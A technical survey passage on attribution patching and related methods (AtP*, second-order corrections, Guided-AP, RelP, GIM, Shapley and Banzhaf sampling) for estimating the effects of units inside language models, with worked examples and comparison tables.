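(contrasting output of the earlier unit − its original output) · gradient at the later unit's input

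Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a circuit-finding method called edge attribution patching (EAP). It scores every edge, ranks them by absolute score and keeps the top k.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Two were IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. In the third, a small four-layer model had to predict the next argument name in a Python function's docstring (its built-in documentation). They measured how well each method separated the edges in the known circuit from the rest. EAP had the highest AUC on two of the tasks, and ACDC had the highest on the other. EAP is also far faster. ACDC tests each edge once, so its number of forward passes grows roughly quadratically with the number of units, although Syed and colleagues describe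 the growth as exponential.

The choice of metric complicates the comparison. Conmy and colleagues had already run ACDC on the same three tasks, along with a gradient score for whole units that is essentially AtP. These are their AUCs for identifying edges:

| Method | Metric | Docstring | Greater-Than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| ACDC | The task's own | 0.972 | 0.461 | 0.589 |
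| Gradient score for units | The task's own | 0.821 | 0.706 | 0.836 |

EAP's gradient score beat ACDC on two of the three tasks when ACDC used the task's own metric, such as the logit difference for IOI. ACDC did better on all three tasks with the KL divergence than with the task's metric. EAP can't use the KL divergence in the same way, because the divergence between the intact model and itself is 0, its minimum, so the gradient there is 0 and every edge would score 0. EAP still beat the KL version of ACDC on two tasks, which suggests that scoring edges instead of whole units helped a lot.

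The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard for scoring. For IOI, wherever the original researchers had drawn a link between two groups of heads, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in the first group to every head in the second. The resulting circuit has 1,041 edges and probably includes some that do nothing, so a method that correctly leaves those out gets a lower score.

Syed and colleagues found that EAP ranked edges well even though many of its individual estimates were inaccurate. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges it keeps, because this worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a later version of EAP by Hanna and colleagues that integrates gradients to make the circuits more faithful.

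### What happens when units are ablated together

AtP estimates single-unit effects without a separate run for each unit, but it doesn't measure joint effects. An experimenter can add up the scores of several units to predict the drop from ablating them together, but this assumes that their effects are additive. The estimated interaction of a pair is then 0 for any network, because it is the sum of the two scores minus those same two scores.

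The four pairs of units from earlier show what this leaves out. Both activations are 1, and ablation sets them to 0:

| Output | Gradients | Sum of estimated drops | Actual joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 + h2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| min(1, h1 + h2) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, h1 + h2 − 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2·h1 − h1·h2 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 |

AtP estimates every single-unit drop in this table exactly. The sum of these estimates differs from the joint drop by the interaction, so even a perfect method for estimating single-unit effects would make the same errors if its estimates were summed.

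Conmy and colleagues tested the redundant pair in a tiny transformer, writing it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), which equals min(1, x + y). The gradient score found neither input. ACDC found one. It deletes the first input it tests, because the other is enough, and that deletion stays in place when it tests the second, so it keeps the second.

Expanding the metric to second order would add terms for pairs of units. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, point out that patching units together brings in these terms, which single-unit scores omit. Even these terms wouldn't reveal the redundant pair, because the cap makes derivatives of every order 0 when both units are on.

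Adding scores can also fail in a linear network. If h2 = h1 and y = h2, both units have a gradient of 1. When both activations are 1, ablating either unit or both lowers the output by 1, but the scores add up to 2. The sum counts the same signal once at each unit it passes through. Nanda therefore adds scores only for units in the same layer. The heads L5H5 and L8H6 in GPT-2 small overlap in a similar way.

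Gradients can still help with interactions if the experimenter recalculates them after ablating something. Nanda suggests this when all but one of the relevant units are already known. In Gong and colleagues' search for backup heads, the increase in AtP scores after they removed the name movers identified backup heads much better than AtP scores from the intact model.

An experimenter who doesn't know which head to start with could ablate each head in GPT-2 small in turn and take a new gradient each time. This would give a rough estimate of the drop from ablating every pair, using about as much compute as 436 forward passes. Ablating every pair directly would take 10,296 runs. Estimating all triples this way would require ablating every pair first. Each gradient covers only the sets that differ by one unit from the set already ablated, so estimating the drop for every subset of n units would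 take at least 2ⁿ/(n + 1) gradients, or about 1.5 × 10^41 for 144 heads.

### Screening first, then patching

AtP's estimates can be wrong, so researchers often use them only to choose which units to patch exactly. Kramár and colleagues patch units one at a time in descending order of the absolute value of their scores, a step they call verification. Screening the neurons in GPT-2 small with AtP and verifying the top 100 takes about as much compute as 104 forward passes, while patching every neuron takes 36,864. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, Kramár and colleagues found the most important units with less total compute this way than by patching units in random order or in groups.

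This remains common practice. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses the same approach for interventions on a model's weights. It tests heads and top-ranked candidates exactly, but gives neurons a first-order score because there are too many to test individually. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) also uses the exact results to improve the estimates for unpatched units, though each estimate is still for a single unit.

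Verification catches false positives because patching a high-scoring unit reveals whether its real effect is small. Occasionally it also removes a useful clue. Nanda notes that AtP may give a high score to a head even when backup heads compensate for its loss, because the gradient doesn't fully account for how they respond. Exact patching then shows only a small drop, and an experimenter looking for large single effects would discard the head.

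False negatives are harder to deal with. A neuron with a large effect but a tiny score might rank 20,000th, and the experimenter would have to patch the 19,999 neurons above it first. Checking that no such neuron exists would mean patching all 36,864, which is the sweep AtP was supposed to replace.

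## What accuracy the gradient estimate loses

AtP measures the metric's slope at the original prompt's activation and assumes that it stays constant up to the contrasting activation. The error depends on how the slope changes between the two. In attention heads, the softmax can make the slope at the starting point almost useless for estimating the effect.

### Saturation

To decide how much to read from each position in the text, an attention head compares a query, computed where the reading happens, with a key from each position it could read. A function called softmax turns these comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid:

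weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s measures how well the key matches the query compared with the other keys. At s = 6, the weight is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025. If the contrasting key lowers s to −6, the gradient predicts a change of 0.0025 × (−12), or about −0.03, but the actual change is −0.995. This problem, called saturation, gives the key an AtP score near zero even though replacing the key removes almost all of the head's attention to this position.

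The gradient can also overestimate a change. At s = 0 the slope is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that moving s to −6 will change the weight by −1.5, but the weight is only 0.5 and can't fall below 0. An experimenter could catch this overestimate with one exact run, but might never test the saturated key.

Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, often where patching changed the attention weights a lot. AtP*, their improved version of AtP, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

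estimated change = (new weights − old weights) · gradient at the weights

If the metric's gradient at the weight is 2, the estimate for the saturated key goes from −0.06 to −1.99.

Recalculating the weights separately for every key would take work proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Changing one key leaves the other weights in the same proportions to each other, which allows a shortcut that reduces the work to the square of the length. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a patch raises the first to 0.75, the other two share the remaining 0.25 in the ratio 3 to 2 and become 0.15 and 0.10. Correcting the scores of all queries and keys this way takes less compute than two forward passes.

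### Effects that cancel

Suppose that patching a unit raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, for a net effect of 0.10. If AtP estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, its estimate of the net effect is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair can produce this kind of near-cancellation, because later units counteract the change.

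AtP* handles this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute scores. In a model with L layers, it divides their sum by L − 1, because a unit always scores 0 when its own layer is blocked. Suppose the unit above is in a 24-layer model and only one later layer responds to it. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the unit's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The GradDrop score is (1.00 + 22 × 0.01) / 23, or about 0.053. That is only half the true effect, but it moves the unit up the list of candidates for exact patching.

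In Pythia-12B, the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected among neurons had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two fit well with the explanation that direct and indirect effects cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect effects with opposite signs.

### AtP* on the Pythia models

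In 2024, Kramár and colleagues tested the repairs on Pythia models, in the same comparison in which AtP had beaten random order and group patching. The repairs reduced the number of important units that AtP missed. Even without the repairs, AtP missed only a small minority of these units, since finding 90% of them took much less compute than finding them all.

GradDrop was less clearly worthwhile. It needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half that if it reuses some intermediate results. It also helped less when results were averaged over many prompts, because a unit's effects tend to cancel on only some prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single pair of prompts. For averages over many prompts, they recommend only the attention repair for heads and plain AtP for neurons.

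They judged the methods by how well they ranked units, so the comparison didn't test how close the scores were to the true effects.

### A formula for the error

Zhang and Wang estimate the size of the error by extending the Taylor expansion behind AtP. Let δ = a′ − a be the change in a unit's activation and g the gradient on the original prompt. Then:

true change = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

AtP keeps only the first term. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes as the activation moves. For an activation that is a single number, ½ δᵀHδ is half the second derivative times δ². If the metric is 3a − a² and a goes from 0 to 1, AtP predicts a change of 3. The second derivative is −2, so the correction is −1, which gives the exact change of 2.

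Doubling δ doubles AtP's estimate and quadruples the second term. The bound on the remainder is proportional to the cube of δ, so it becomes eight times as large. A larger difference between the two activations therefore makes both AtP and the correction less reliable.

The correction uses the product Hδ, which takes one extra backward pass to calculate by differentiating the number g · δ. This is called a Hessian-vector product (HVP), and it avoids calculating all of H, which for one GPT-2 small head would contain 64 × 64 = 4,096 second derivatives.

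For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path from a to a′ into several equal steps and recalculate both derivatives at the start of each. Applying their formulas to the sigmoid shows why this matters:

| Change in s | True change in weight | Gradient only | One corrected step | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −6 | −0.995 | −0.030 | −0.206 | −0.991 |
| 2 to −6 | −0.878 | −0.840 | −3.399 | −0.907 |
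| 0 to −6 | −0.498 | −1.500 | −1.500 | −0.508 |

In the saturated case, a single correction recovers only about a fifth of the effect. In the middle row, it makes a nearly correct estimate much worse, because the curve bends sharply at the starting point and then straightens out. It does nothing in the last row, because the second derivative at 0 is 0. Five steps give good estimates in all three cases.

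The same formula gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a unit's reliability score as the size of the correction divided by the size of AtP's estimate:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |g · δ|)

Despite its name, a high score means the estimate is unreliable. The score is 0.33 for the metric 3a − a² and about 6 for the saturated sigmoid. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the heads and neurons tested. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. Experimenters still have to calculate the correction, because it is part of the score. They can use the score to choose units for the multi-step version or for exact patching.

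### Errors in eight settings

Zhang and Wang's main measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error over the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects. The table also includes integrated gradients, which here averages the gradient at ten points between a and a′ and multiplies the average by δ.

| Model and task | AtP | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients |
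|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | not run |
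| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | not run |

The multi-step correction removes most of the error on the IOI task in three of the four models, and it can change which heads a search keeps. Head L4H11 in GPT-2 small has the seventh-largest exact effect, 0.765, but AtP estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. A single corrected step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, so a search that kept the top 20 heads would include it.

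Pythia-410M on IOI shows the same pattern as the middle row of the sigmoid table. With one correction the error more than doubles, and with five smaller steps it falls slightly below AtP's.

The remaining errors on factual recall are harder to explain, because shorter steps would shrink them towards zero if they came only from the curve between a and a′. Five corrected steps and integrated gradients agree to within half a percentage point on factual recall in Pythia-410M and Gemma-2-2B, but both are far from the exact effects. The same thing happens on IOI in Pythia-410M, where the error of integrated gradients stayed at about 18% when the number of steps rose from 10 to 35. Both methods may be estimating a slightly different intervention from the one in the exact runs, for example one that covers different positions in the text, and more steps would not fix that.

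AtP is also much less accurate for large units. In GPT-2 small, its median error was 5% for single heads and 42% for the running sum that carries every unit's output forward. One corrected step reduced these to about 1% and 14%.

### Where the curvature is

Zhang and Wang attribute most of AtP's error to the network after the patched unit, and little to the unit's own activation function. For attention heads this is true almost by definition, because Zhang and Wang patch the head's output and every nonlinear operation comes after it.

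Their results for neurons suggest the opposite. In Pythia-2.8B, AtP's median error was 35.4% when it estimated the effect from a neuron's value before the activation function, and 6.2% when it used the value after. An exact patch has the same effect in either place, so most of the difference probably comes from the activation function.

The chain rule shows how both sources contribute. If z is the value before the activation function f, and a = f(z) is the value after it, the second derivative of the metric is:

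d²M/dz² = (dM/da) × f″(z) + (d²M/da²) × f′(z)²

The first term comes from the neuron's own curve and the second from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang tested a correction based only on the neuron's curve and got an error above 750%. But the correction they describe, ½ f″(z)δ², leaves out dM/da, the factor that converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the metric, so its failure doesn't show that the neuron's curve is unimportant.

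Kramár and colleagues had already avoided most of this problem without extra computation by taking neuron activations after the activation function. With this choice, one corrected step reduced the error in the Pythia models by only 2% to 7%.

### Whether the correction saves any runs

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one corrected step and ten for five steps, equivalent to about four and twenty forward passes. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head and has no error, so it is the better choice when each head needs its own correction.

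The correction is worthwhile only if one calculation serves many heads, as AtP's backward pass does. Zhang and Wang describe doing this with a single Hessian-vector product that covers the changes in all heads together. But for head i, half of the resulting number is:

½ δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, summed over all other heads j

Only the first part is the correction for patching head i alone. The rest comes from that head's interactions with all the other heads. Zhang and Wang's accuracy figures and running times may therefore come from different calculations. The table gives another reason for doubt, because they call integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B, at about 25 GPU-days per task, but report results for the five-step correction, which by their own count requires the same computation per head.

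*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* shares the calculation properly by multiplying each unit's change by +1 or −1 at random before taking the product, then multiplying that unit's result by the same sign. A unit's own term contains its sign twice and so doesn't change, while the terms for pairs flip at random and average out over repeated draws. A few products then give a rough estimate of every unit's own curvature. Stronger interactions between units make the estimate noisier, so more draws are needed.

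### Correcting the rest from a few exact runs

The main method in that paper, Guided-AP, needs no second derivatives. It patches some units exactly, compares the results with AtP's estimates and uses the errors to correct the estimates for the units it hasn't patched.

On a single prompt, AtP's errors for many neurons in a layer tend to have the same sign. Guided-AP divides the neurons into eight groups by the size of their AtP scores and patches a few from each. It adds the median error to the estimate of every unpatched neuron, then uses its remaining runs to patch the neurons with the highest scores. If five sampled errors were 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.90, the median would be 0.03 and the mean about 0.21, and adding the mean would distort nearly every estimate. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

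Spreading the sample across the groups is essential. When the researchers calculated the shift from the highest-scoring neurons instead, the error in Gemma-2-9B on IOI was 1.93 times as large as with no shift. High-scoring neurons have unusual errors, which are a poor guide to the errors of other neurons.

Guided-AP can also learn from earlier prompts. If AtP misjudges a head in the same way each time, the average error on those prompts can correct its average score on new ones. The percentages reported for the two uses describe very different gains:

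| | One prompt | Many prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Units | MLP neurons | Attention heads |
| Quantity estimated | Effect on that prompt | Average effect over all the prompts |
| Exact runs on the new prompts | 256 per layer | None |
| Compared with | Using the same running time to patch the highest-scoring neurons | AtP with no correction |
| Reduction in mean absolute error | 17% to 26% (Gemma-2-9B) | 75% to 79% (factual completion, two Qwen models) |

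The reduction for many prompts looks larger partly because the comparison is easier. The baseline there uses no exact runs, whereas the single-prompt baseline gets as much compute as Guided-AP. The exact runs on earlier prompts also use compute, and the researchers estimate that making up for it takes 500 to 2,700 new prompts where the correction helps.

Guided-AP adds little for someone who only wants to find the most important neurons on one prompt. Both it and the baseline found nearly all of the top ten. Guided-AP adds the same number to every unpatched estimate, which can't change their order, so it mostly improves the estimated sizes of thousands of small effects. If those sizes matter, it can save a lot of time. To get the total error on IOI in Gemma-2-9B below 1% of the total effect, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while patching the highest-scoring neurons took 16.4 seconds.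 On subject–verb agreement, patching was faster, at 0.4 seconds against 1.3.

Learning from earlier prompts can also make the estimates worse. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error of the average effects by 52%. The researchers had measured heads mainly on prompts where their AtP scores were large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical of the others. They found no clear gain on subject–verb agreement.

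### Integrated gradients, RelP and GIM

Three other methods change how the gradient is calculated. Some find good circuits even though their scores are poor estimates of the effect of ablating one unit.

Integrated gradients comes in two versions. The one in Zhang and Wang's table moves a single head from a to a′ and leaves the others alone. With enough steps it should recover that head's exact effect, but it costs more than exact patching, so it is useful mainly as a benchmark. The version that researchers use to find circuits moves all the units together and takes one forward and one backward pass per step, however many units there are. Here are its scores for three pairs of units whose activations both go from 1 to 0:

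| Output | Exact drop for each unit | AtP score for each | Integrated gradients, moving both | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h1 + h2) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| max(0, h1 + h2 − 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| h1 × h2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

AtP's scores exactly match the drop from ablating each unit alone, while the scores from moving both units are all off by 0.5. But the latter add up to the joint drop in every row, and they reveal the redundant pair, which AtP and single ablations miss. Faithfulness tests ablate many units together, so a method that gives both redundant units a high score can do better on these tests than one that correctly gives each a score of zero.

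*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) presents GIM (gradient interaction modifications), which makes a similar trade-off. Where the network multiplies two activations, GIM divides the gradient by two. For h1 × h2, each unit scores 0.5, so the scores again add up to the drop from ablating both units, but each is half the drop from ablating that unit alone. GIM also spreads out the attention weights when calculating gradients and treats the rescaling in LayerNorm as fixed. Both changes are meant to remove the influence of self-repair. Exact patching of a single unit includes self-repair, so a score that excludes it measures a different effect.

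Zhang and Wang's results fit this explanation. On their measure for the top five heads, GIM did worse than AtP in 12 of 13 settings, with an error of 54.7% on IOI in GPT-2 small. In a separate test that wasn't limited to the top heads, GIM reduced the error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM may therefore worsen the estimates mainly for the heads with the largest effects, which experimenters are usually looking for.

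*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining predictions, and takes the same number of passes as AtP. For example, GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) between 0 and 1, which RelP treats as a constant. At x = −1, the output is −0.159 and the slope is −0.083. Moving x to 0 raises the output by 0.159, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.083. RelP uses Φ(−1) = 0.159 as the slope and predicts the rise correctly. RelP isn't always exact, though. If x moves from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1, but RelP predicts a rise of only 0.32.

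Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's scores with exact patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for AtP and 0.956 for RelP. RelP is much better at picking out the layers that matter, but correlation ignores scale, so scores that were all half the right size could still have a correlation of 1. RelP also holds attention weights constant, so a unit that matters only because it changes the attention weights in later heads would score 0. AtP* recalculates those weights to account for such effects.

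In Pythia-70M, RelP found circuits for subject–verb agreement that were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less compute.

More accurate estimates of single effects often lead to more faithful circuits. Zhang and Wang tested this on MIB, a benchmark that restores a growing number of a method's top-ranked edges and measures how much of the model's performance returns. The five-step correction beat both edge attribution patching and integrated gradients on both measures in five of six settings. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, however, integrated gradients scored 3.29 for recovered performance and the correction scored 2.15, even though the correction estimates the effects of single heads in that model with an error of only 6.6%.

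### Second derivatives for pairs

Single drops can't reveal interactions, however accurate the estimates, but the part of H that links different units contains some information about them. If H₁₂ holds the mixed second derivatives for units 1 and 2, which measure how unit 1's gradient changes when unit 2 moves, then to second order:

I(1, 2) ≈ −δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

The formula has a minus sign because a drop is the negative of the change in the metric. For h1 × h2, the mixed derivative is 1 and both changes are −1, so the formula correctly gives −1.

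Mixed derivatives can detect a dormant backup. In Gong and colleagues' construction, y = q + (1 − q) × b, the backup b has a gradient and second derivative of 0, so a second-order correction doesn't change its individual score. But the mixed derivative for q and b is −1, which gives the correct interaction of +1. The mixed-derivative formula still misses a redundant pair behind a hard cap.

Measuring all the pairs among n units should take only n Hessian-vector products, rather than the order of n² that Zhang and Wang give, because a product that moves only one unit gives that unit's mixed terms with every other unit. The resulting table still has about n²/2 entries. In GPT-2 small, the 10,296 pairs of heads would take 144 products, and the about 680 million pairs of neurons would take 36,864.

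These terms can be a large part of the total. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, measured tables of second derivatives for random blocks of 32 units in one layer of a small image classifier. Entries linking different units made up about 85% of the total. They fill 97% of a table that size, so each is typically smaller than a unit's own entry. Asiaee then replaced half the units in that layer with constants. Recalculating the scores as units were replaced, instead of scoring them all once at the start, raised agreement with the original network under further interventions from 58.4% to 61.4%.

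Estimating higher-order interactions requires higher derivatives. In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) apply integrated gradients repeatedly to score pairs, triples and larger sets of input features. Using a model trained on 500 examples, they recovered the pairs and triples in a formula with eight inputs. Their scores divide the credit differently from I(T). For x1 × x2, with both inputs going from 0 to 1, they give half of the total change to the pair and a quarter to each input, whereas I(T) assigns the whole change to the pair.

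Each additional order also multiplies the size of the table by the number of features. A table of third-order scores has 512 entries for eight inputs and would have about 3 million for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A fourth-order table for those heads would have 430 million.

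## Sampling random subsets to estimate average effects

Subset sampling ablates random groups of units and averages the results to estimate what each unit contributed. It measures the effects of large changes directly, whereas gradients predict them from the effects of tiny ones. It needs only forward passes, so it also works with metrics such as accuracy that have no useful gradient.

### Ablating units at random

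Choose a probability p. Before each run, decide at random whether to ablate each unit, with probability p and independently of the others, and then record the drop. After many runs, the score of a unit u is:

score(u) = average drop of the runs with u ablated − average drop of the runs with u intact

Every run counts towards every unit's score. If the probability p of ablating each head is ½, a run on GPT-2 small ablates about 72 of the 144 heads. The drop from that run goes into the ablated average for those heads and the intact average for the rest, so 1,000 runs give each head about 500 measurements with it ablated and 500 with it intact. If each run ablated one head, 1,000 runs would give each head about seven measurements with it ablated.

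The single effects of the other units appear in both averages, so with enough runs they cancel. Interactions with u don't cancel. Here are the redundant pair and the jointly needed pair from earlier, with both activations at 1:

| Output | Average drop, h1 ablated | Average drop, h1 intact | Score of h1 | Drop from ablating h1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, h1 + h2) | p | 0 | p | 0 |
| max(0, h1 + h2 − 1) | 1 | p | 1 − p | 1 |

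In the redundant pair, removing h1 matters only in the fraction p of runs where h2 is also removed. In the jointly needed pair, it matters only in the remaining 1 − p, where h2 is still present. More runs won't bring these scores closer to 0 and 1, because the method estimates the average effect of removing h1 across random subsets, not the effect of removing h1 alone.

The interactions defined earlier give the general formula. An interaction I(T) affects a run's drop only if the run ablates every unit in T. If u is in T and already ablated, the chance of that is p for each of the other members, so:

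score(u) = D(u) + p × (sum of u's pair interactions) + p² × (sum of its triple interactions) + …

Kramár and colleagues prove this for pairs and call the second term the estimator's bias. The score equals the single-unit drop when effects are additive, and approaches it as p goes to 0. The score approaches the recovery as p goes to 1 if the replacement values come from a contrasting prompt and the units cover the whole network. The name mover L9H9 had a drop of 0.29 and a recovery of 2.58, so the choice of p can change the score greatly.

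### Banzhaf and Shapley values

Game theorists studied these averages long before anyone applied them to neural networks. They wanted to divide a group's winnings among its members when each one's contribution depends on who else takes part.

With p = ½, all subsets are equally likely and the score is the Banzhaf value, which dates from 1964. Averaging the score over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. The average of p over that range is 1/2, the average of p² is 1/3, and so on, so the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members. The usual formula is:

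φ(u) = (1/n) Σ [D(S and u) − D(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|), summed over all sets S that leave out u

Here C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula averages the extra drop from ablating u over the sets of each size, then averages over the sizes. An exact calculation requires the drop for every subset, which takes 2ⁿ runs.

The table compares the scores for one unit in several small networks. The last row comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Its inputs are two symptoms, fever and cough. The sickness score is 2 if a patient has both, 5 if the patient has only one, and 0 if the patient has neither.

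| Network, with everything on | Ablated alone | p = 0.03 | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two units is enough | 0 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both units are needed | 1 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any one of three units is enough | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| h1 and h2, or h3 and h4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Fever and cough | −3 | −2.76 | 1 | 1 |

Sampling random subsets identifies all four units in the fourth network, which neither ablating nor restoring units one at a time could do. For the patient with both symptoms, the sign of the cough's effect depends on how we measure it. Removing only the cough raises the score from 2 to 5, but averaged over the cases with and without fever, having a cough adds 1.

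These averages also lose information. The first two rows have opposite structures but the same Banzhaf and Shapley values, so telling them apart requires scores at another p or an estimate of the interaction. The averages lose even more for parity, because every switch has an average effect of zero at p = ½.

Shapley values always add up to the drop from ablating everything, while the Banzhaf values of the three redundant units add up to only 0.75. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, argue that values often don't need to add up to the total, because many users need only a ranking. They study the value of training examples, measured by the accuracy of models retrained on subsets. They prove that within a broad family of such averages, the Banzhaf value tolerates the most noise before it misranks two examples. On 20 images, Shapley rankings from retraining with different random seeds had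 an average correlation of only 0.038. A trained network gives the same output for the same prompt and ablation, so tolerance to noise matters less for units, unless each run uses a small random batch of inputs.

### Estimating Shapley values from random orders

Permutation sampling is a common way to approximate Shapley values. It ablates the units one after another in a random order, without restoring any, and credits each unit with the extra drop its ablation causes. It then repeats this with new orders and averages each unit's credits. In the redundant pair, the unit ablated second gets credit for the whole drop of 1, so over many orders each unit's average approaches ½.

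One order takes about n runs, and each run is used for only two units, as the "after" for one and the "before" for the next. *One Sample Fits All* (2024) points out that no estimator built from such differences can use every run for every unit. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) describes a way around this limit, which is to sample whole subsets, sort them by size, and compare the average for sets of size s that contain the unit with the average for sets of size s − 1 that don't.

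However, using every run for every unit is not always better. *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"* (2023) explains that permutation sampling has much lower variance when n is small, because it measures each unit's extra effect directly. For example, if ablating each of 144 heads causes a drop of d and the heads don't interact, a single random order gives every head's value exactly. With random masks at p = ½, the other 143 heads add noise to every comparison, so it takes about 14,300 runs to reduce the standard error to a tenth of d.

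Regression removes much of this noise while using every run for every unit. It fits a score for each unit so that the sum of the scores predicts the drop, which accounts for the other units' effects without relying on them to average out. In the additive case, 145 runs with suitably varied masks are enough for an exact fit. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses regression to estimate Banzhaf values and ranks the most important features more accurately than the difference of averages does.

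### How many runs the averages need

Suppose the drop varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ. With m runs and p = ½, each average uses about m/2 of them and has a variance of 2σ²/m. The difference of the two has a variance of 4σ²/m, so:

standard error = 2σ / √m

If σ is 1, a standard error of 0.01 takes 4 / 0.01² = 40,000 runs, and halving the error takes four times as many.

The number of units doesn't appear in the formula, though it can affect σ. For 144 heads on one prompt, sampling takes 40,000 runs, while an exact sweep takes 144. For the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small, the two methods take about the same number of runs. Sampling is more useful when the experimenter wants an average over many prompts. Sweeping the neurons on 1,000 prompts takes 37 million runs, but subset sampling can pick a random prompt for each run, which makes the variation between prompts part of σ.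 The experimenter then needs only 1,000 additional runs of the intact model.

With that many neurons, some will get high scores by chance. If the standard error is 0.01 and no neuron has any effect, the largest score will still be around 0.04. Experimenters therefore need to patch the top candidates exactly, as they do after AtP.

### Choosing p

For other values of p, the standard error is σ / √(m·p(1 − p)). With p = 0.01, 10,000 runs ablate each unit only about 100 times. If σ stayed at 1, a standard error of 0.01 would take about a million runs. In practice, σ shrinks as p gets smaller, because a run that ablates few units usually does little damage. In an additive network, the smaller σ exactly offsets the smaller number of ablations per unit, so the standard error doesn't depend on p.

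A large p creates a different problem: most runs may come from a broken model. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) found that Inception-v3, an image classifier, stops working after losing a random 10% or so of its filters. At p = ½, almost every run would therefore give an accuracy near zero whether or not a particular filter was intact, so all the filters would score close to zero. In a model that degrades more gently, the scores would be larger, but they would describe how units behave in a heavily damaged network, which might not be how they normally work.

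Kramár and colleagues wanted to estimate single-unit effects, so they had a reason to keep p small. They tried 0.01 and 0.03 after noticing early on that larger values consistently did worse. In a large model, even 0.01 ablates many units at once, about 369 neurons in GPT-2 small.

### Shapley values for input features

Lundberg and Lee brought Shapley values into wide use for explaining predictions with a method called SHAP. The "players" are input features, and removing a feature means filling it in with typical values from a dataset. Their regression method, KernelSHAP, gives each sampled subset a weight:

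weight = (n − 1) / (C(n, s) · s · (n − s))

Here s is the number of features the subset keeps. With four features, subsets that keep one or three each have a weight of 1/4, and those that keep two each have a weight of 1/8. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up to the total change in the prediction. With these weights, a regression on all subsets gives the exact Shapley values, and a regression on a sample estimates them.

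In 2017, Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and another that used only 3 of 100. KernelSHAP needed fewer model runs than permutation sampling to reach similar accuracy. Explaining a single prediction about a handwritten digit still took 50,000 runs.

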